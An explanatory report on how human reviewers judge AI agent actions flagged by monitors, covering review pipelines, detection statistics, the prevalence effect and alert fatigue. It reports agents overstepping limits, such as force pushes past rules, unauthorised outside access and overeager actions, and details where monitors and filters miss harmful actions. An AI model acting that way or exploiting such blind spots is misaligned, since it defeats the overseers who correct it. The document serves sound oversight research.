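# Training and calibrating the people who review AI actions flagged by automated monitors

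## What human reviewers do in an AI monitoring system

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can answer questions and also carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands and sending requests to other computers. The companies that develop these models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also use agents heavily for their own work, such as safety research and training new models. Nobody has time to read everything the agents do, so the companies use other AI models, called monitors, to check the records. A monitor scores how suspicious an agent's actions are and flags the most suspicious ones. A human reviewer then looks at each flagged action and upholds the flag if they find a real problem, or dismisses it if they don't.

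The underlying worry is misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists the cases the company fears most: an agent might deliberately do safety research badly, hide a weakness in code for a later model to use, or copy itself out of the company's computers. The behavior Anthropic has actually seen is more mundane. Models sometimes work around an obstacle in ways they should not in order to finish a task.

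### From tool call to verdict

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to add a change to shared code, and a rule blocks the change. The agent then tries a "force push", a command that overwrites the shared copy with the agent's version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions attempted force pushes among the security-sensitive actions that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, took on rare occasions.

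The command is a tool call, which is text that the model writes and other software carries out. The software logs the call along with the engineer's request, the agent's earlier steps and their results, and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. This record is called the transcript, or trajectory.

The monitor receives all or part of the transcript. By April 2026 Anthropic had two monitors for its internal agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One receives only what the agent wrote. The other also receives the prompt, and it checks a sample of the traffic plus everything the first monitor flagged. A monitor that checks one action in four can still cover most of a long task, because each check includes the steps that led up to the action.

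If the force push scores high enough, it is flagged, but the flag must pass a second filter before a person sees it. In February, Anthropic used another model to remove common types of false positives (harmless actions that look suspicious) and a summarising tool to condense what remained. In April, the second stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts.

The second stage can also drop real problems. Anthropic added five transcripts of attacks staged by its own staff to a day's traffic, and the second stage escalated four of them, though five is a very small test. In real use, Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, twice deleted computing jobs en masse by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage escalated neither, probably because Anthropic had tuned it towards the gravest kinds of sabotage.

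If the force push stays flagged, it goes to a researcher in AI control, the field that tries to keep AI systems safe even if their aims turn out to be bad. The reviewer has the summary and can open the transcript to judge whether the engineer's request covered a forced overwrite or the agent bypassed a rule it should have respected. If the reviewer dismisses the flag, the overwrite stands. If the reviewer upholds it, it goes to colleagues on the company's internal chat, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. They may undo the damage, search for similar actions, patch the security hole, or change how the company trains its next model. They are less likely to fully investigate a rare failure with no clear route to a major incident.

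Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment but is less sure about subtle cases, where the evidence is ambiguous.

### Before the action runs, or after

The reviewer in this story sees the agent's action only after the agent has overwritten the code. Reviewing actions after they happen is usually called offline monitoring. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published anything about their offline monitoring.

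Late review is reasonable when someone can reverse the damage, or when the damage is small compared with the value of learning that a model misbehaves. Anthropic defends its system on roughly these grounds. But some actions are irreversible, and the delay before review can be very long. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts from such tests, after the fact.

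The alternative to offline review is to step in before the tool call runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into kinds, which the company built for its own test environments that summer. When the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The person therefore reviews a halted task instead of a finished one. A false alarm interrupts somebody's work, whereas in offline review it takes up only the reviewer's time.

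The employee using an AI tool can also stop an action before it runs, and is easily confused with the dedicated reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually asks this employee before it runs a command that is not on their list of permitted ones, although most users let routine steps through automatically. The employee knows the task and wants it finished. They see commands one at a time, nearly all of them harmless and none flagged by a monitor. The dedicated reviewer did not ask for the work, starts the transcript without knowing the task, and sees cases that one or more models have already marked as worrying. Because of these differences, including how often something is really wrong, careless approval by users would not show that reviewers are careless.

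### How much reaches a person

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures for the system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test whether the system detects it. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts went to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents.

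That is at most about one trajectory in 10,000, or some 45 alerts a week.

In February 2026, Anthropic's monitor produced on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A control researcher read the summaries that survived filtering and about 20 full transcripts, or roughly one transcript for every 500 flags. By April, researchers were reviewing about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring. A security blogger's commentary on that edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also puts the figure at about 50.

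At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people read a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and software selects that fraction. Both companies end up with about 50 cases a week, but these are different kinds of cases. OpenAI's are conversations that crossed a severity level, and the company's own tests inflate the count. Anthropic's are the transcripts that its pipeline picked out as most concerning.

A later search followed the same pattern at a much larger scale. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. Because this was a one-off search of old records, it is weak evidence about a reviewer's ordinary week, but it does show that even a large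 human review queue would cover only a small fraction of the transcripts.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a monitor sorts harmful actions from harmless ones, and a made-up example is the easiest way to keep them apart. Its error rates come from a real system. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse by the user and attach a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. Misuse by users is a different target from misbehaviour by agents, and agreement with another classifier is not the same as being right. The rates serve here only as plausible numbers. Apply them to a million agent actions of which 100 are harmful:

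| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,077 | 989,923 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of actions in the stream that are harmful, which is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. *Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, which is 78 out of 100. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, which is 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, which is 78 out of 10,077, or about 0.8%.

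People often run the last two together. A false positive rate of 1% sounds as though 99 flags in 100 must be sound. In the example fewer than one in 100 is, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, and 1% of a huge number swamps 78% of a small one. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If harmful actions were ten times as common, precision would rise to about 7%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would have nearly the same effect. Higher recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still have a precision of only 1%.

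This is why companies put a second filter between the monitor and the reviewer. Suppose the filter drops 95% of the flags and keeps four in five of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's did in its small test. About 504 flags remain, of which 62 are harmful, so precision rises from under 1% to about 12%. But the filter also discards 16 harmful actions that the monitor caught. The monitor had already missed 22, so 38 of the original 100 harmful actions never reach a person.

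In live traffic, a monitor's false positive rate is much easier to estimate than its recall. Anthropic's two monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April, and if hardly any of that traffic is harmful, those shares are close to the false positive rates. Recall is harder to measure because missed actions never reach the review queue. Companies therefore build synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing actions a misaligned agent might take, and check how many the monitor flags. In February, Anthropic reported 91% recall on 187 subtle synthetic attacks. OpenAI instead pointed out that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own. GovAI objects, fairly, that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It would also like companies to report how many synthetic attacks their reviewers escalate.

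The base rate is the most uncertain of the four. As of February, neither Anthropic's monitor nor its employees had found an action in real use that would contribute significantly to one of the catastrophes the company worries about. A reviewer there could correctly go months without upholding a flag of the most serious kind.

Reviewers also have a recall, which is the share of harmful flagged actions they uphold, and a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless flagged actions they uphold. In the example, if a reviewer upholds only half of the 62 harmful flags, the company ends up with 31 catches out of 100, although the monitor caught 78. The system assumes that reviewers will recognise a harmful action when they see one. Anthropic has reason to doubt this from a related task, in which people judge flags on the practice environments it uses to train its models. In August 2026 Anthropic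 disclosed that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, and that the flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

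## How a reviewer decides, and why rare threats are missed

When Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on its training environments, they may have been unable to tell a flawed environment from a sound one, or they may have noticed that something was wrong but wanted stronger evidence before saying so. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, measures people's ability to tell the difference separately from how much evidence they require.

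### Two overlapping curves

In the earlier force push example, the agent went around a rule, which looks bad, but the engineer did ask for the change, and engineers sometimes overwrite shared code on purpose. Suppose the reviewer reduces all this to a single score for the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. Harmful actions will score higher on average, but there will be many exceptions, since a clumsy action that the engineer allowed can look worse than careful sabotage. On a graph, the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for harmful actions further to the right.

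Where the scores of harmless and harmful flags overlap, no rule sorts every case correctly. The reviewer can only choose a threshold and uphold every flag that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms (harmless flags upheld) and hits (harmful flags upheld).

Psychologists call the distance between the two peaks d′ ("d-prime") and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The larger d′ is, the more different harmful and harmless actions look to this reviewer. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but if they have the same width, the reviewer's verdicts reveal the distance:

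d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the reviewer's recall, and the false alarm rate is their false positive rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A second formula gives the position of the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, or c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

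When c is zero, the threshold lies halfway between the peaks. A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence than that to uphold a flag.

Suppose a reviewer upholds 80% of harmful flags and 20% of harmless ones. Their d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and their c is zero. After colleagues complain about the false alarms, the reviewer cuts the false-alarm rate to 2% without getting any better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Since z(2%) is −2.05 and d′ is still 1.68, z(hit rate) is now 1.68 − 2.05 = −0.37, which means the hit rate has fallen from 80% to about 36%.

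A manager who tracked only accuracy would see the change as an improvement. If 1% of flagged actions are harmful, the share of correct verdicts rises from 80% to 97%, because nearly all the verdicts concern harmless actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check recommendations, notes that an overseer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good from bad or because it has become more suspicious, and a single score cannot separate the two. Counting only hits is no better, because it rewards people for suspecting everything, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work.

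The same paper addresses the problem of perfect scores. A reviewer who upholds all five harmful flags in a short test has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of harmful cases, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of six, or 92%. With so few cases, the resulting d′ is still very rough.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight of AI. They want researchers to study which features of the task, the system and the person affect people's ability to detect errors, and which affect their willingness to report them. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of reviewers. It describes a difficulty that baggage screening mostly avoids, which is that nobody can judge whether a person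 correctly detected an unfair output without first choosing a standard of fairness. Agent transcripts pose a similar problem. If two reviewers disagree about whether the engineer's request covered a force push, at least one of them will appear to have a poor d′, even if each applies their own standard consistently.

### Where the threshold should be

Suppose that, after reading the transcript, the reviewer thinks the action is harmful with probability P. If they uphold the flag, the expected cost is (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. If they dismiss it, the expected cost is P × the cost of a miss. Upholding is therefore the cheaper choice when

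P ÷ (1 − P) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

P depends partly on the base rate p, here the share of harmful actions among the flags that reach the reviewer. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier this evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. Bayes' rule connects them: P ÷ (1 − P) equals the likelihood ratio × p ÷ (1 − p). Substituting this into the inequality gives the best threshold:

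uphold when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Now suppose 1% of flagged actions are harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither conclusion, so this reviewer should uphold a flag on very weak evidence, and even when the evidence somewhat suggests the action is harmless.

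The answer is very sensitive to the costs. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 and a base rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmful flags upheld | Harmless flags upheld |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 99% | 70% |

The last row would be hard to put into practice, because colleagues who received 70% of the harmless flags would soon have no time to investigate any of them properly. The formula leaves this out by assuming that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are.

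The base rate matters just as much. In the previous section's worked example, about 12% of the flags that survived the second filter were harmful. For the gravest kinds of sabotage, the figure may be far below 1%. If it were one in 10,000, and a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of about 10. Even at that threshold, the reviewer in the table would miss about 70% of the harmful flags. A higher d′ or a better filter would help more than adjusting the threshold.

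### What people do when targets are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that false alarms also fell when tools were rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

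Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the experiment with small changes. Their volunteers also searched for tools, and the instructions asked them to keep moving but stressed that they must not miss anything. Among the ten volunteers who could not correct their answers, misses rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. False alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.22% to 0.06%. With these averages, the formulas above give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three conditions, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. By this measure, the volunteers were just as good at telling tools from other objects when tools were rarer, but they needed more evidence before reporting one.

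Professionals, who have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

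A stricter threshold may not account for all of the extra misses in the clinic. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, which was too small a change to be statistically significant, and on those figures d′ was also somewhat lower in the clinic (about 1.4 against 1.8). The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, but this ought to have made them more careful at work, where they believed that real patients depended on them.

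People aren't necessarily making a mistake when they become stricter as harmful cases get rarer. The formula also requires more evidence in that situation, and Evans and colleagues think that caution about rare events is usually sensible. Running the formula backwards shows what relative weights on misses and false alarms would justify the thresholds people actually used. At 2% prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers behaved as if a false alarm were about three times as bad as a miss, the reverse of what their instructions implied. The radiologists in the clinic behaved as if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. These are rough figures from group averages, but a company that considers missed sabotage 1,000 times as bad as a wasted investigation would want its reviewers to be much more lenient than either group.

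Reading a transcript is quite different from searching a picture. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the experiment closest in subject matter. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so the result depends on the group as a whole. The participants also had other work to do, which makes them more like an employee who approves an agent's commands than a dedicated reviewer.

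Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks an email filter stops, the more likely people are to miss the ones that get through. This does not carry over directly to AI monitoring, because a monitor removes the actions that look harmless rather than the attacks. That raises the share of harmful actions in the review queue, which should make the reviewer's job easier. The paradox returns if models become better behaved, or if other software blocks the obvious bad actions before they run, because a smaller share of flags will then be real and reviewers will have less reason to expect a real one.

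How often reviewers miss a threat may also depend on how rare that particular kind of threat is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in the study spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap could come from lack of practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. Reviewers of AI agents would have the same problem, because they see plenty of agents working around obstacles but may never have seen one sabotage safety research.

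Pooling verdicts does not automatically remove the effect either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it both in individuals who labelled images and in crowds that combined several people's judgments. Combining judgments usually reduced errors. In one of the experiments, however, when only 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets and combining their judgments did not help. If each of three people independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote misses about 57%.

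### Feedback and expectation

The prevalence effect has held up across many studies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, while d′ did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier explanation for that pattern. Most of the studies used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and very few went below 1%, although the gravest AI incidents are probably rarer than that.

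The shift was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly every correct answer is "nothing here", so the feedback mostly confirms dismissals. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappears. Wolfe's large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), found the usual effect with feedback and a weak tendency in the opposite direction without it. Recent experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, which Caruso and colleagues review, also found that people became stricter only when they received feedback. The blood-cell experiments found this in both experts and novices.

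The opposite tendency is called prevalence-induced concept change. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals who check identity documents, describes the classic demonstration. People sorted dots into blue and purple, and as blue dots became rare, they began to call purplish dots blue. Apparently they noticed that they had not said "blue" for a while and began to apply the word more broadly. A reviewer could do the same with "suspicious" and uphold flags for trivial oddities because they have seen nothing worse recently. This seems more likely with agent transcripts than with luggage, since permitted and forbidden shortcuts are much harder to tell apart than dangerous and harmless objects.

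Reviewers of AI actions seldom learn whether a dismissal was right, but they may still be subject to the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback either and found the full effect. They did announce before each set of pictures whether targets would be common or rare, so expectation alone may be enough to cause it. A reviewer at an AI company already knows that most flags are false alarms. Colleagues also investigate only the flags that a reviewer upholds, and they often find nothing, which could plausibly teach the reviewer to uphold fewer.

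Experimenters can move the threshold back by changing what people expect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised detection. It gave people short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, along with feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people had lowered their threshold without getting better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota told people doing a mammogram task that they were missing more cancers than they really were, and people overcorrected by reporting cancer too often.

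### A stricter verdict or a shorter search

A person can miss a rare target by looking at it and deciding that the evidence is too weak, or by ending the search before reaching it. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity makes both errors more likely, because it raises the threshold for identifying a target and shortens the time people are willing to search. A transcript reviewer makes the first error if they read about the force push and decide that the engineer probably allowed it, and the second if they read only the summary and never open the transcript.

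There is good evidence that people give up early. Typical answers in Fleck and Mitroff's study took less than three seconds, and volunteers answered about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit. Eye-tracking studies of baggage search, reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), show that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. But slowing people down does not solve the problem. When Wolfe's group penalised volunteers for answering too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. For displays with moving objects, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses to how much evidence people require rather than to early quitting.

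Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people were simply pressing the wrong key. They let another ten volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, the volunteers missed only 10% of targets after corrections, compared with 27% before, which suggests that people had often seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. This complicates the result above, in which d′ stayed constant while c rose, because a habit of pressing "absent" produces the same numbers as a stricter threshold. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that people still often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Such slips probably matter little for a reviewer who spends several minutes on a transcript.

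Two studies from 2026 point to attention instead. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that adding test pictures with known answers and feedback reduced misses, though people neither changed their threshold nor inspected more objects. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, some of what looks like strictness is inattention. Suppose the reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms dismisses three flags in ten without taking them in, but judges the rest exactly as well and as strictly as before. Hits fall to 56% and false alarms to 14%, so d′ drops to about 1.2 and c rises to about 0.5. Verdicts alone can't reveal the cause, so a company would also need to record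 whether reviewers opened the transcript and how far they read before dismissing the flag.

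## Alert volume, filtering and fatigue

How far a reviewer reads before dismissing a flag depends partly on how many other flags are waiting. That number depends mostly on the monitor's threshold, the suspicion score above which it flags an action.

Suppose a system logs 1,000,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. The company can run its monitor at setting A, which flags anything mildly suspicious, or at setting B, which flags only actions with higher scores:

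| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | about 10,009 | about 1,007 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| Reading time | 834 hours | 84 hours |

Setting A would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers working 40 hours a week, and setting B about two. One flag in 1,100 is for a harmful action under A, compared with one in 144 under B. Switching from B to A would show reviewers two more harmful actions and 9,000 more harmless ones. That is 375 more hours of reading for each additional harmful action, whether or not a reviewer upholds the flag.

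A company with a fixed number of reviewers has to raise the threshold until they can review all the flags in the hours available. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats review capacity as a limit in this way and reports how much each monitor catches at a fixed false positive rate. It allows rates of up to 10%, which is fine for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate would mean 100,000 flags a week here.

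### What a second filter saves and loses

The other way to shorten the queue is to add a second filter, like the one behind Anthropic's internal monitors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar filter. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow the coding agent's actions, instead of the user. Fixed rules first let through actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing code that the user can easily restore. Everything else goes to the classifier's first stage, which answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage gets the same input and reasons before deciding.

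Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also increased misses. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went further than its user would have approved, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, or from three or four actions to about nine. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

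The second stage removed 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also discarded 11% of the overeager actions it had caught. In the million-action week, the first stage alone would produce about 85,000 flags, which would take about 7,000 hours to read. Using both stages would cut this to about 4,000 flags and 334 hours, and would miss roughly one more harmful action. The second stage is clearly worth using for a company that can't hire the 170 reviewers the first stage alone would require.

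The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request for Claude to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force push, which the request did not obviously give. Human reviewers also have to judge whether a user has authorised a force push, so a filter like this one would tend to discard the flags for which their judgment is most useful. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

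False alarms are also less of a problem in auto mode than in a review queue. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms therefore just make the agent try again, whereas each one in the example takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time.

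### Choosing which flags people read

Even setting B produced 1,007 flags, about 20 times the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers were reading each week in April, so somebody has to decide which flags people see.

If the scores are reasonably accurate, reviewing the highest-scored actions first lets reviewers find the most real problems per hour. But they will see only the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor already detects, and will learn nothing about harmful actions that it scores low.

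A reviewer could instead start with the cases where the monitor is least certain. This makes sense if the aim is to correct the monitor, since those are the classifications a reviewer is most likely to change. However, this approach can still leave new types of attack unreviewed, because a monitor that has never encountered a type of attack may classify it as harmless with high confidence.

In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) tried to deal with confident mistakes of this sort in software that detects network intrusions. They assumed that people could check a tenth of all cases, and began with a queue of those the detector was least certain about. Their method can replace up to a third of that queue with cases that look odd in context. For example, the detector may classify a device as harmless but most of the devices connected to it as malicious. That pattern is normal for a shared server,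 so the method also accounts for the type of device. People first review some cases from each list, and the full swap goes ahead only if the new list seems to contain more mistakes.

On average, this corrected more of the detector's errors than reviewing only the least certain cases, including more errors on unfamiliar attacks. It's less clear how much this would help with AI agents. Tao and Jiang weighted missed attacks and false alarms equally, and they used the correct labels instead of human verdicts, which might be wrong. Agent actions also have no existing network of neighbours, although a company could compare an action with what other agents did on similar tasks.

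Neither scores nor uncertainty reflects how much damage an action could do. Suppose one flag has a 30% chance of being an unwanted edit that the engineer can undo in a minute, and another has a 2% chance of being the deliberate destruction of research data. If the second outcome is 100 times as bad, the second flag deserves attention first, because 2% of 100 is more than 30% of one. Auto mode already sorts partly by stakes when it lets easily reversible edits through without a check. But sorting by stakes requires someone to estimate the damage in advance, and the estimate can be wrong because an action that looks trivial can be one step in something serious.

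Random samples avoid all of these biases, but they are nearly useless for catching rare threats. Under setting B, three harmful actions a week go unflagged among about 999,000 others. A reviewer who read 100 of those at random each week would find a harmful one about once every 64 years. Random samples work well for more common problems. If agents dodge a rule in 1% of unflagged actions, the same reviewer has a 63% chance of finding at least one case in the first week.

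Reviewers could reasonably spend most of their reading time on flags with both a high score and high stakes, and reserve a fixed share for odd cases and randomly chosen ones. Without that fixed share, they will skip these cases in busy weeks, since they rarely turn out to be urgent.

### Approvals, alarms and overrides

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission requests, and cites this figure when discussing "approval fatigue", the tendency of people to stop looking closely at what they approve. Users may well be fatigued, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a user with perfect judgment would approve 99% of them, while a user who approved 93% without reading anything would let through nearly all of the bad ones. Distinguishing the two users requires knowing how many bad requests each approved, which Anthropic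 does not report. At least some users were paying attention, because some of the 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the request.

Security teams have dealt with too many alerts for much longer than reviewers of AI actions have. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Spending five minutes on each of even 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours, so staff could not review most alerts carefully. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack, and the alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

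About 27% of the alerts concerned attacks that had failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the alarm correctly detected an event that had a legitimate reason. The force push from the earlier sections would be a benign trigger if the engineer had allowed it. The monitor would correctly detect that the agent had overwritten shared code, but the reviewer would still be right to dismiss the flag. Giving the monitor a record of what the engineer had permitted might help with these cases, but making it better at recognising force pushes would not.

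Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The paper also recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware, and security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, which is plausible but can't be established from one ignored alarm.

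Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and drugs that interact badly. Doctors often override the warnings. As with the 93%, the override rate includes both sensible and careless decisions, since a doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. To know whether its doctors are paying attention, a hospital has to look at which warnings they overrode.

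### Learned distrust

If reviewers miss more problems when there are more flags, they may have stopped trusting the monitor, be in a hurry, or be losing attention. These causes call for different remedies. Distrust builds up over weeks of false alarms, and a short break won't fix it. Time pressure rises and falls with the queue and can affect even reviewers who have just started work. Fading attention, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, should get worse during a session and better after a break. A company could begin to separate these causes by recording, for every verdict, how long the queue was and when the reviewer last rested.

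Laboratory work on distrust of alarms goes back decades. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises several experiments in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then responded to roughly that share of alarms. When people could check the alarms, they checked unreliable ones more often and took longer to respond. When they couldn't check, they tended either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all. A reviewer who has only a short summary of an agent's actions is close to being unable to check, and when fewer than one flag in 100 is real, the efficient habit is to ignore them.

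The paper's own experiment had 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists. They played junior security analysts and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities in an implausibly short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

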